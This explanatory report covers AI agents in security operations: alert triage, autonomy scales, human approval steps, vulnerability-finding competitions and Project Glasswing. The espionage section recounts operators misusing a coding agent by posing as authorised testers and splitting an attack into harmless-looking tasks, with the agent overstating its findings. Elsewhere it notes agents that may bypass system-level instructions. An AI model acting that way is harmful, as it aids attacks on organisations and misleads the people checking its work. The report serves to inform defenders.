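# Agentic AI in cybersecurity: autonomous security work and the risks of acting without human review

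## Security operations and AI agents

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations run their own SOC and others pay an outside company. Many SOCs work around the clock, and most are small. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) puts the typical size at two to ten people. Their staff spend much of the day on alerts, which are notices from detection software that some activity looks suspicious. For each alert, they have to decide whether an attack is under way and what to do. Organisations have begun to hand part of that work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal.

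### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a payroll employee works in Dublin and has never logged in from another country. At 02:40 one night, someone enters the employee's user name and password from an internet address in Portugal, and detection software raises an alert.

Software of this kind keeps a history of each account's logins and compares new ones with it. Microsoft's "new country" detection, for example, uses stored past locations. Its "atypical travel" detection compares the time between two logins from distant places with the time the journey would take. It first has to learn a new user's habits over 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes sooner.

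An analyst takes the alert from a queue and starts triage, which means deciding whether to close it or pass it on for deeper investigation. The correct password is weak evidence that the login is legitimate, because attackers steal passwords. The analyst therefore checks the logs, the records that devices, applications and cloud services keep of their activity. Searching each source separately would take too long, so most SOCs gather their logs in one searchable system, called a SIEM (security information and event management) system. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) explains plainly how it works.

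Under Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risky logins, an analyst checks whether the person has used the application, device and internet address before, whether the company has registered the device, and whether the person is travelling. Microsoft suggests keeping a database of known travellers for this last check. The analyst also checks whether anyone has tried other accounts from the same address, and what activity followed the login, since a large download from a new location is a strong sign of trouble.

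The analyst also has to rule out innocent explanations. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a computer's traffic through a server somewhere else. Microsoft describes a home worker whose laptop sends some traffic directly and some through a VPN in another country, so the worker seems to be in two places at once. The simplest check is to ask the employee, by telephone rather than by email or chat, because an attacker who controls the account may be reading those messages.

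The analyst would close the alert if the travel record showed a trip to Lisbon and the login came from the employee's usual laptop. But the company has no record of the device or of a trip. At 02:51 someone set up a mailbox rule that forwards a copy of every email to an outside address. The employee is presumably asleep and does not answer the phone.

The analyst therefore escalates the alert to a person or team for deeper investigation. Larger SOCs have tiers for this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a first tier that triages alerts, a second that investigates incidents, and a third that hunts for hidden attackers and does forensic work.

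An escalation is more useful when it comes with sound reasons, but analysts seem to be worse at explaining alarms than at judging whether they are real. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six cases drawn from that SOC's own alarms. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. The sample is small and comes from a single SOC, but the results are a reminder that human triage, the standard against which people will judge agents, also has errors.

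Security teams also have to contain attacks, which means limiting the damage by, for example, isolating a computer from the network or disabling an account. Here the analyst blocks the payroll account and ends its open sessions, which logs out any intruder and prevents them from logging back in. Containment often comes before the investigation is complete. Microsoft recommends resetting the password or blocking the user as soon as an administrator suspects that an attacker can impersonate them, and investigating further afterwards. But if the login was genuine, the company has locked out a payroll clerk, perhaps on the day it pays salaries.

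SOCs prepare playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps for responding to common situations. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software can run some playbooks automatically. For example, a playbook can isolate the source of an event in the network (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). The Directorate's guidance treats these automatic actions as a complement to human responders.

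The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that 76% of organisations used predefined playbooks to automate the path from detection to response, although only 13% had fully integrated automatic responses. SANS is a security training institute, and the security company Rapid7 sponsored the survey. A playbook's weakness is that the people who write it have to foresee each case. A playbook that disables any account used from a new country on an unknown device would stop the thief in Portugal, but it would also lock out an employee who bought a new phone on holiday there.

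### Counting right and wrong decisions

A triage decision is a false positive if it treats harmless activity as an attack, and a false negative if it treats a real attack as harmless. A false positive takes up a colleague's time or locks out an employee, but after a false negative, nobody may ever look at the alert again.

A security team might receive 100 alerts in a day, 10 from real attacks and 90 from harmless activity. Suppose the team escalates 16 alerts, of which eight are from real attacks and eight are from harmless activity. The eight harmless alerts it escalated are false positives. The team closes the other 84 alerts, including two from real attacks, which are false negatives.

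- **Precision** is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks: 8 out of 16, or 50%.
- **Recall** is the share of real attacks that the team escalates: 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the remainder, 2 out of 10, or 20%.

Raising one of the two measures usually lowers the other. If the team becomes more cautious and escalates 40 alerts, it may catch all ten attacks, but precision falls to 25% and the second tier has more than twice as many alerts to read. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a team that closed every alert unread would make 90 correct decisions out of 100, the same as the team in the example, with a recall of zero.

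People in the field also call an alert a false positive when the activity behind it turns out to be harmless, whatever the analyst decided. Surveys mostly use the term this way.

### Why most alerts are harmless, and what the volume does

Attacks are so rare compared with ordinary activity that most alerts are false alarms, even when the detection software is good. If attackers make 10 of the 100,000 logins in a week, a detection rule that catches all 10 and wrongly flags just 1% of the rest will raise about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues trace the formal version of this argument, the base-rate fallacy, to work by Axelsson more than two decades ago, and count it among the main causes of today's alert overload.

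Tighter rules would produce fewer alerts but miss more attacks, so those who write the rules tend to make them broad.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses 115 million network alerts that the SOC of an American supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022. The SOC's team of nine faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although an automatic system handled some of them from 2020. Only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed.

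Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate reason. The traveller's login from Lisbon is an example. It did come from a new country, so measuring location more accurately would not prevent the alert. Only local knowledge, such as a travel record, can show whether the login was legitimate.

The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so the proportions found there may not apply to an ordinary company. Yang and colleagues also found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

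Company networks produce large numbers of alerts too. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from a single detection tool in one company. Six rules generated all of them. The company also ran several other tools.

TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) gives a wider average from a 2026 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The average organisation in the study generates 4,330 alerts a day, has seven people to handle them, and investigates 37%. That is roughly 230 alerts per person, or about two minutes for each in an eight-hour day. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) includes a similar calculation, in which giving ten minutes to each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. The Ponemon and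 SANS figures warrant some caution because security vendors paid for both documents, and Crogl, which commissioned the Ponemon study, sells AI for this work. But the two academic measurements leave little doubt that alert volume is a real problem.

Analysts who spend their days on harmless alerts begin to miss the real ones, an effect called alert fatigue. According to Ndichu and colleagues, some analysts silence whole categories of alerts or skim the queue by the tool's severity scores, shortcuts that leave gaps a careful attacker can use. In a well-known case, the breach of the American retailer Target, security tools raised alerts but the SOC did not act on them in time.

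### How an agent works

The volume of alerts and the rigidity of playbooks both explain the interest in agents. In a survey with 444 respondents, SANS (2026) found that 79% of SOCs already used AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Many of those tools only score alerts or write summaries for a person to use. An agent goes further by choosing its own next step and having other software carry it out.

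*The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) describes an AI agent as a language model combined with tools, memory and planning.

- The **model** is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more text. The text it receives at a given moment is its context. For a security agent, the context holds the operators' instructions, the alert, a description of each available tool and everything the tools have returned so far.
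- The **tools** are ordinary programs that the agent can use, such as a log search or a command to disable an account. The model cannot run them itself. It writes a tool call, a request that names a tool and supplies the details, and other software executes it.
- **Outside data** is whatever the tools bring back: log entries, the company's list of devices, the travel record, published lists of addresses that attackers have used.
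- **Memory** is information that the system stores outside the model and puts back into the context when needed. A model by itself retains nothing from one request to the next. The surrounding software has to supply the record of the investigation again at every step, and it may also keep notes from earlier cases, for instance that this employee visits Lisbon every spring.
- **Planning** is the model's choice of what to do and in what order. Some agents write out a list of steps first and revise it as results arrive, while others only ever choose the next step.

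These parts run in a loop. The model reads its context and produces a tool call. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and either makes another call or ends the investigation with a decision. On the payroll alert, the loop might run like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result added to the context | Model's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
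| 1 | Search the logs for the account's logins over the past 30 days | All earlier logins came from Dublin, on one laptop; the new one came from an unfamiliar device | Find out whose device it is |
| 2 | Look up the device in the company's inventory | No match | Look for a trip |
| 3 | Query the travel record | No trip on record | See what the account did next |
| 4 | Search the logs for the account's activity since 02:40 | A new mailbox rule forwards all email to an outside address | Escalate |
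| 5 | Open a case for the second tier, with the evidence attached | Case number | Stop |

The model chose each of these steps during the investigation, whereas a playbook follows steps written in advance. If the second step had turned up the employee's own replacement laptop, and the third a flight to Lisbon, the model could have skipped the fourth and closed the alert. The quality of the investigation therefore depends on what the model chooses to look for and when it stops looking. The model's only information about the incident is the text in its context, so if it searches the wrong dates and gets nothing back, it has no login history to work from.

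Researchers have built test environments around this loop. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents one alert at a time, with no other evidence, and the agents had to decide what to retrieve from a working SIEM filled with recorded activity. They could retrieve related alerts, search for everything involving a given user or address, count alerts over a period, look for unusual spikes and combinations, and identify a computer from its number in the system. The simplest looping agent in the study could make at most five tool calls per alert before it had to escalate or dismiss the alert and give its reasons. A later section covers how often such agents decide correctly.

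The tools in that test environment only read data, so the worst an agent could do was give a wrong answer. If a company connects a tool that disables accounts to the same loop, the agent can lock the payroll account at 02:55, before anyone in the SOC has looked at the evidence.

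## How agentic AI differs from generative AI

Generative AI produces text, code or images for a person to use. An analyst working on the payroll alert might paste the login record into a chat assistant and ask what it means. The assistant might reply that someone has probably stolen the password and suggest blocking the account, and the analyst would decide whether to do so. An agent built on the same language model could search the logs and block the account itself.

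The assistant and the agent differ in three respects, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another.

- **Autonomy** is how much happens between one human decision and the next.
- **Integration** is which systems the AI can read and which it can change.
- **Decision-making** is whether the AI chooses the next step itself or follows a step that people fixed in advance.

### What the definitions include

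In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and the other cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) defined generative and agentic AI in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance describes generative AI as AI that creates new content, commonly for people to use or act on. Agentic AI builds on generative AI by connecting to software systems, which lets agents reason, plan and act "without requiring human intervention".

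That definition covers all three dimensions: integration (the connection to software), decision-making (reasoning and planning), and autonomy (the absence of human intervention). But elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies describe agentic systems as operating without *continuous* human intervention, which is a weaker condition. An agent that investigates alone for two minutes and then asks a person before locking an account meets only the weaker condition. The weaker condition fits the rest of the guidance better, since the agencies also recommend mandatory human approval for some steps.

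*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system in which a language model makes the central decisions. The model plans, uses tools, acts on an outside environment and adapts its next actions to the results it observes. The definition doesn't depend on how much people are involved. The survey measures autonomy on a separate scale, so a system that asks permission before every action is still an agent. This seems the better choice for security work. If the definition included autonomy, a company could stop its system from counting as an agent by switching on an approval setting, even though the system could still reach the same accounts and computers.

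Nir Kshetri's 2025 article in *Telecommunications Policy* appears to put more weight on integration, based on the account in DHInsights' *New risks loom as agentic AI positions itself to reshape cybersecurity* (2025). Traditional AI models work with bounded inputs and outputs, while agentic systems interact with outside tools and databases, and each connection is another possible point of failure. DHInsights also lists long-term memory and continuous learning among the features of agentic systems. Learning is a doubtful test of whether a system is an agent, because much of what looks like learning is stored memory, and the model itself doesn't change.

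According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), no definition of an agent has become standard, and even leading AI companies emphasise different properties. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", is mainly about autonomy, while Anthropic's, which describes models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", is mainly about decision-making. A security team that buys an "agent" therefore learns little from the word and still has to find out what the product can change and whose approval it needs first.

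### Five systems compared

The table sets out how five systems might handle the payroll alert.

| System | Autonomy | Integration | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning detector | Checks logins continuously, but a person or another program has to act on each alert | Reads login records; changes nothing except the alert queue | Scores every login by the same procedure |
| Playbook | Can go from alert to locked account with no human decision | Reads and changes whatever its authors connected to it | Follows steps and branches that people wrote in advance |
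| Chat assistant | Stops after each reply | Reads what the analyst pastes in; changes nothing | The model may suggest a step, but the analyst chooses |
| Agent that can only read | Runs several searches in a row, then gives a verdict | Reads logs, the device inventory and the travel record; changes nothing | The model chooses each search and when to stop |
| Agent that can change systems | Depends on the settings: a person may approve every change, or none | Reads the same sources; can also disable accounts and isolate computers | The model chooses each search and each change |

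The playbook contains no language model, but it has more autonomy and integration than the chat assistant. It differs clearly from the agents only in decision-making.

Autonomy and integration also vary independently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine an agent that runs large numbers of calculations in the background without supervision. It has high autonomy, but its only tool is a calculator, so it can affect almost nothing. Another agent might have wide reach through its many tools but little autonomy, because it keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

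An agent with read-only access can still cause harm if the security operations center (SOC) lets its verdict close an alert. A wrong verdict can then hide a real attack from analysts, even though the agent has not altered any account. An agent that only searches the logs and reports to an analyst changes nothing.

### Cases that test the definitions

A playbook that disables any account used from a new country on an unknown device acts within seconds, without a person or model considering whether it should. It is not agentic AI under the Five Eyes guidance, which requires an AI model that interprets the situation and makes decisions. It also does not meet the definition that Shahriar and colleagues use.

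The playbook counts as an agent under older, broader definitions from computer science. Feng and colleagues cite the textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Lassiter and Bent describe a long-established type, the reactive agent, which works entirely from rules linking conditions to actions, as the playbook does.

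The narrower definition is more useful here because playbooks and language-model agents fail in different ways. A playbook responds to the same conditions with the same steps, so a team can run it on last year's alerts and see which users it would have locked out. An agent may handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing a playbook, but the agencies warn that agents can act differently even when their prompts appear identical, so a successful test is weaker evidence of future behavior for an agent than for a playbook.

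A chat assistant with no tools is harder to classify if a separate program carries out its advice after five minutes unless someone objects. At 02:55, for example, the assistant might recommend disabling the payroll account. If the analyst on shift is busy and doesn't object, the program disables the account at 03:00. Autonomy is high because no person made the decision, and integration is high because the program can disable accounts.

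This setup runs the same loop as an agent if, after 03:00, the program sends the result back to the model and the model recommends another step. If everything stops after one recommendation, it is closer to a one-step playbook in which a model picks the step.

The length of the delay also matters. The SANS workload calculation allowed analysts ten minutes for each alert. At that pace, an analyst would be only halfway through the evidence when the five-minute delay ended, and would have to object before finishing the check.

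In the last case, an analyst has to approve every action and approves them all without reading them. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers *design* an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and the scale that Shahriar and colleagues use describes the authority that designers intend a system to have. By either definition, this system has little autonomy, even though the analyst reviews nothing.

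If autonomy means how much a system does between human decisions, approving its suggestions without reading them greatly increases its autonomy, because the person clicking has not decided anything about the alert. A product's design shows what control is available, which a company needs to know when choosing one. To find out how much control people exercise, the company has to look at its own records. If an analyst approved all 200 suggestions on a shift and took three seconds over each, the approval step was not working as a check.

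### Why the model alone does not determine autonomy

None of these cases depended on how good the model was. When the model writes a tool call to lock an account, the surrounding software can show it to an analyst as a suggestion, hold it until the analyst agrees, or execute it at once. The model's output can be identical in all three settings. Shahriar and colleagues note that, on their own scale, a copilot and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves an action before it happens. Autonomy is therefore a property of the whole system, including the model, the software around it, the permissions and the people on shift.

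Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy regardless of how capable it is. They acknowledge that capability may influence autonomy, and in practice it limits which levels developers can choose. For example, a model that loses track of an investigation after five searches is of little use for an hour of unsupervised work.

The design also has to work when the model does something unexpected. According to the agencies, agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and some can create further agents to handle parts of a task. An instruction in the prompt to ask before disabling an account works only if the model follows it. If the software that executes tool calls blocks the action until an analyst approves it, the safeguard works even when the model ignores the prompt, unless the model finds another way to disable the account.

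### A scale of autonomy for security operations

Scales of automation are older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, took their inspiration from the levels of driving automation that the car industry uses. Their scale has five levels, here applied to the payroll alert:

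- **Level 0, manual.** The analyst searches the logs and blocks the account by hand.
- **Level 1, assisted.** Software scores the alert and recommends an action. The analyst decides and carries it out.
- **Level 2, semi-autonomous.** The system prepares the response and may take routine steps itself, but it waits for the analyst's approval before critical ones, such as locking a privileged account.
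- **Level 3, conditionally autonomous.** The system locks the account itself. Analysts supervise, and step in when it reports uncertainty or an unfamiliar pattern of attack.
- **Level 4, fully autonomous.** The system handles the whole incident, including recovery. People set policy and audit its decisions from time to time.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for the payroll clerk, because that is where a system becomes able to lock the account without anyone's agreement. Mohsin and colleagues place automated playbooks at Levels 2 and 3, alongside systems in which a model chooses the steps. That is reasonable for a scale of autonomy, but a buyer cannot tell from the level how a system makes decisions.

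Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system. All four range from 0 to 1, as do the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which set how heavily complexity and risk count. Suppose locking the payroll account has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.8, and trust is 0.5. With both weights at 0.5, A is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7, which falls in Level 3, and the system would lock the account itself. With both weights at 1, A drops to 0.4, on the border between Levels 1 and 2, and a person would have to approve the lock first.

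The answer to the practical question therefore depends on weights that somebody has to choose. The formula also gives full autonomy whenever trust reaches 1, however risky the task. It is best read as shorthand for the sensible idea that people should delegate less when a task is complex or risky and more when they have good reason to trust the system, and its result should not be treated as a measurement.

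The same level number can mean different things on different scales. Level 3 is the top of Shahriar and colleagues' four-level scale, but on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale it describes an agent that leads the work and regularly consults its user. Some scales also mix autonomy with capability. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), a system moves up from Level 0 to Level 4 partly by gaining tools, planning and continuous learning, so the scale has no obvious place for a capable agent that asks permission before every action.

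### Offensive and defensive agents in research

Shahriar and colleagues applied their scale to the research literature in a survey that first appeared in October 2025 and has since been revised. They compared 47 offensive systems, which look for and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, with 35 defensive ones, which do work such as detecting attacks, triaging alerts and repairing flaws. They left out systems that do both.

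| Level | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0: only makes recommendations | 0 | 5 |
| 1: copilot that assists a person | 3 | 15 |
| 2: does parts of the work alone, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3: works from start to finish with little or no human intervention | 39 | 5 |
| **Total** | **47** | **35** |

83% of the offensive systems reached the highest level, compared with 14% of the defensive ones. HPTSA, a typical offensive system, uses a planning agent to create other agents that specialise in particular kinds of software flaw. CORTEX, a defensive system, works under human supervision and divides alert triage among agents that analyse behaviour, collect evidence and reach a verdict.

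Shahriar and colleagues also report that 86% of the defensive systems keep a human approval step, compared with 17% of the offensive ones. This restates the previous finding, because they counted every system below Level 3 as having such a step. The count includes the five defensive systems at Level 0, which take no actions to approve. Without those five, 25 of the 35 defensive systems, or 71%, can act to some degree and still have a human checkpoint, which is well above the 17% for offensive systems.

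Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference largely to different tolerance for risk. Offensive agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where mistakes harm nobody, and they get immediate feedback on whether an attack has succeeded. A defensive agent that wrongly quarantines a computer may interrupt a company's business. The mix of tasks probably matters too. The survey includes 27 papers on detecting attacks but only six on responding to them, so much of the defensive research covers tasks that give a system little to execute.

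A count of research prototypes cannot show how autonomous the products in use are. It gives a prototype nobody has installed the same weight as one in wide use, and it omits products that no paper describes, even if thousands of companies use them. Researchers also choose settings that suit an experiment. A team testing an attack agent in a sandbox has no reason to add an approval step, while a criminal might want one to avoid discovery, and criminals do not publish their designs. On the defensive side, customers may be able to switch off a built-in approval step, or may approve every action without reading it.

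The evidence about real deployments is thinner and mixed. Shahriar and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues, which found that language models in working SOCs mostly served as assistants. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes agentic systems as only beginning to emerge in security operations, particularly as extensions of existing automation. But some commercial defences already act alone. DHInsights describes a product from the security company Darktrace that learns a network's normal traffic and blocks unusual activity without waiting for human review. To compare products as the survey compares prototypes, researchers would need to know which actions each product takes by default and how many customers have changed those settings.

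## What changes when an agent carries out a whole security task

Supporters expect an agent that handles a task from start to finish without waiting for a person to work faster, let a team do far more at once, change its plan as it learns more, and require less skill from the people in charge. Attackers can gain in the same ways. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* warns that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks and lets less skilled attackers do work that used to require specialists. Lazer and colleagues expect agents to help both sides adapt.

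Much of the best evidence concerns vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers use to break in. Researchers can often check an agent's work on these by testing whether an input crashes the program. The evidence from SOCs is harder to interpret. The Directorate's example of a SOC where AI shortens response times is hypothetical, and an agent's two-minute verdict saves time only if it is correct.

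### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams had qualified from 42 entrants. Each finalist had built a system that searched real open-source programs for vulnerabilities and wrote patches to fix them. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, the systems could use the internet only to reach approved language models and whatever they needed to build the software.

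*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 programs, most of them newly written so that no language model could have seen them in training. Some tasks required a system to search a whole program, and others only a recent change to it. An input that triggered a flaw earned up to two points, and a working patch up to six. Points fell by up to half as the deadline approached, and systems that submitted many wrong answers lost part of their score. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

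DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The figures for the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws found. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task: a triggering input, a patch, a correct judgement on a warning from another tool, or a bundle linking several of these. One flaw can therefore account for several tasks, which makes it misleading for DARPA to compare the cost per task with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw.

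The same presentation puts total spending at $359,000, which works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. A single system would probably need less, since seven teams were searching for the same flaws and some of the money went on finding other flaws. But the figure leaves out the salaries of the people who spent two years building the systems.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software and work with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities when this effort ended in March 2026. Those discoveries are better evidence of practical value than the planted flaws, although the prize money also paid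 for human work that a normal user would have to fund.

### Adapting during the task

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs to see how much the language models had contributed. Fuzzing automatically feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed.

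Many of those 22 flaws lay behind conditions that random changes to an input almost never satisfy. A program might check that a file is a valid spreadsheet before it reaches the faulty code. The models could read the program, work out what kind of file it expected and write a script to produce one. If the attempt failed, some systems sent the model information about how far it had got. This kind of adaptation worked best when the task narrowed down where to look, and 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that covered only a recent change.

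The systems were much worse at handling problems in their own computing environment. Wireshark, a large program for inspecting network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space once the systems had built it for testing. Zhang and colleagues think this is the most likely reason that the second- and third-placed systems stopped scoring partway through, though the records are not enough to prove it. Another system ran out of memory on its main computer and never recovered.

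The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, and estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. A person could have fixed the filling disk in minutes, but the rules prohibited human intervention.

### Scale and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tested the claim about scale on a much larger body of software. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. The organisations used it to look for vulnerabilities in their own software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by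 early June.

Outsiders cannot check most of that number, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing it, but they can check the part of the programme in which Anthropic itself searches open-source software. *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German AI news site KIberblick, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) give the figures from Anthropic's public dashboard for 2 November 2026.

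| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that the model produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix.

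VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is much more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and counts 217 repaired flaws. KIberblick points out that this count covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the 629 include every finding for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The larger figure seems the better measure of repairs, but it is still only 12% of the findings reported.

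VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that the findings matter little, but the number would also be low if Anthropic were finding flaws before attackers did.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was unclear how much the model improved the ability to find them in practice. The dashboard cannot resolve that uncertainty, because a count of findings depends on how much software people search as well as on how good the model is. It does show that agents can produce tens of thousands of possible vulnerabilities.

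### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

The best-known evidence about attackers is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The group's operators told the model they worked for a security firm running authorised tests, and split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

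Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match.

The agent also overstated what it had found, reported login details that did not work, and presented public information as secret. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic sells the model and is the only source for the percentages, so nobody outside the company can say how it divided the work between the humans and the agent. Even if the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, that figure measures only how much work it did, and the decisions left to humans may have mattered most.

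Intruders in general are getting faster. CrowdStrike, a company that sells security software, measures how long criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to another one. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024, and a fastest case of 27 seconds. At the average pace, the thief who logged in to the payroll account at 02:40 would have reached a second computer by 03:09. These figures cover only intrusions that CrowdStrike saw, including ones in which nobody used AI, so they do not show that agents caused the change. A later section discusses whether such speeds justify letting defensive agents act alone.

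### Whether people need less skill

The espionage campaign is weak evidence that agents replace expertise. A state-backed group chose the targets, built the software around the model and checked its output. The agent seems to have saved the group a great deal of work its members already knew how to do.

The AI Cyber Challenge is a better test. Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams in the final, had language models write more than 90% of its system's code and still came fourth. But only 23% of the patches its system submitted were correct, the lowest rate among the finalists that Zhang and colleagues discuss. By contrast, engineers at Trail of Bits, a security company, used their own knowledge to divide the work into well-defined steps. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models and came second.

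Anyone with a chatbot can now send in a vulnerability report, and many people do. Górny (2026), in *The next circle of security hell*, explains that the developers who receive these reports have to judge how serious each one is, based on how people use the software, and whether a suggested fix would break something else. He doubts that they always have the expertise or energy to do this. So far, agents have lowered the skill needed to produce a finding much more than the skill needed to judge one.

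### How errors accumulate

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent completes five steps without error 77% of the time, ten steps 60% of the time and 20 steps 36% of the time. To complete ten steps without error 90% of the time, it would need to get each one right about 99% of the time.

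In the AI Cyber Challenge, two of the planted flaws in curl, a program for transferring data, lay behind several rounds of encryption or encoding. To trigger them, a model had to work out every transformation correctly on its own, and no system did. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving models tools to check their intermediate results.

Checks of this kind can beat the formula. Suppose that a check after each step catches 80% of errors, and that the agent then tries the step once more, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability

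0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and ten steps succeed about 89% of the time, up from 60%. With a check that caught every error, the figure would be about 98%. But the calculation assumes that the second attempt is a fresh one. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably make the same mistake again, and then the check gains little unless someone else steps in.

#### When the check is a proof

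The clearest case of checking and retrying is a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, announced in October 2026. They used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Such proofs used to be rare because they took experts years. For example, verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years.

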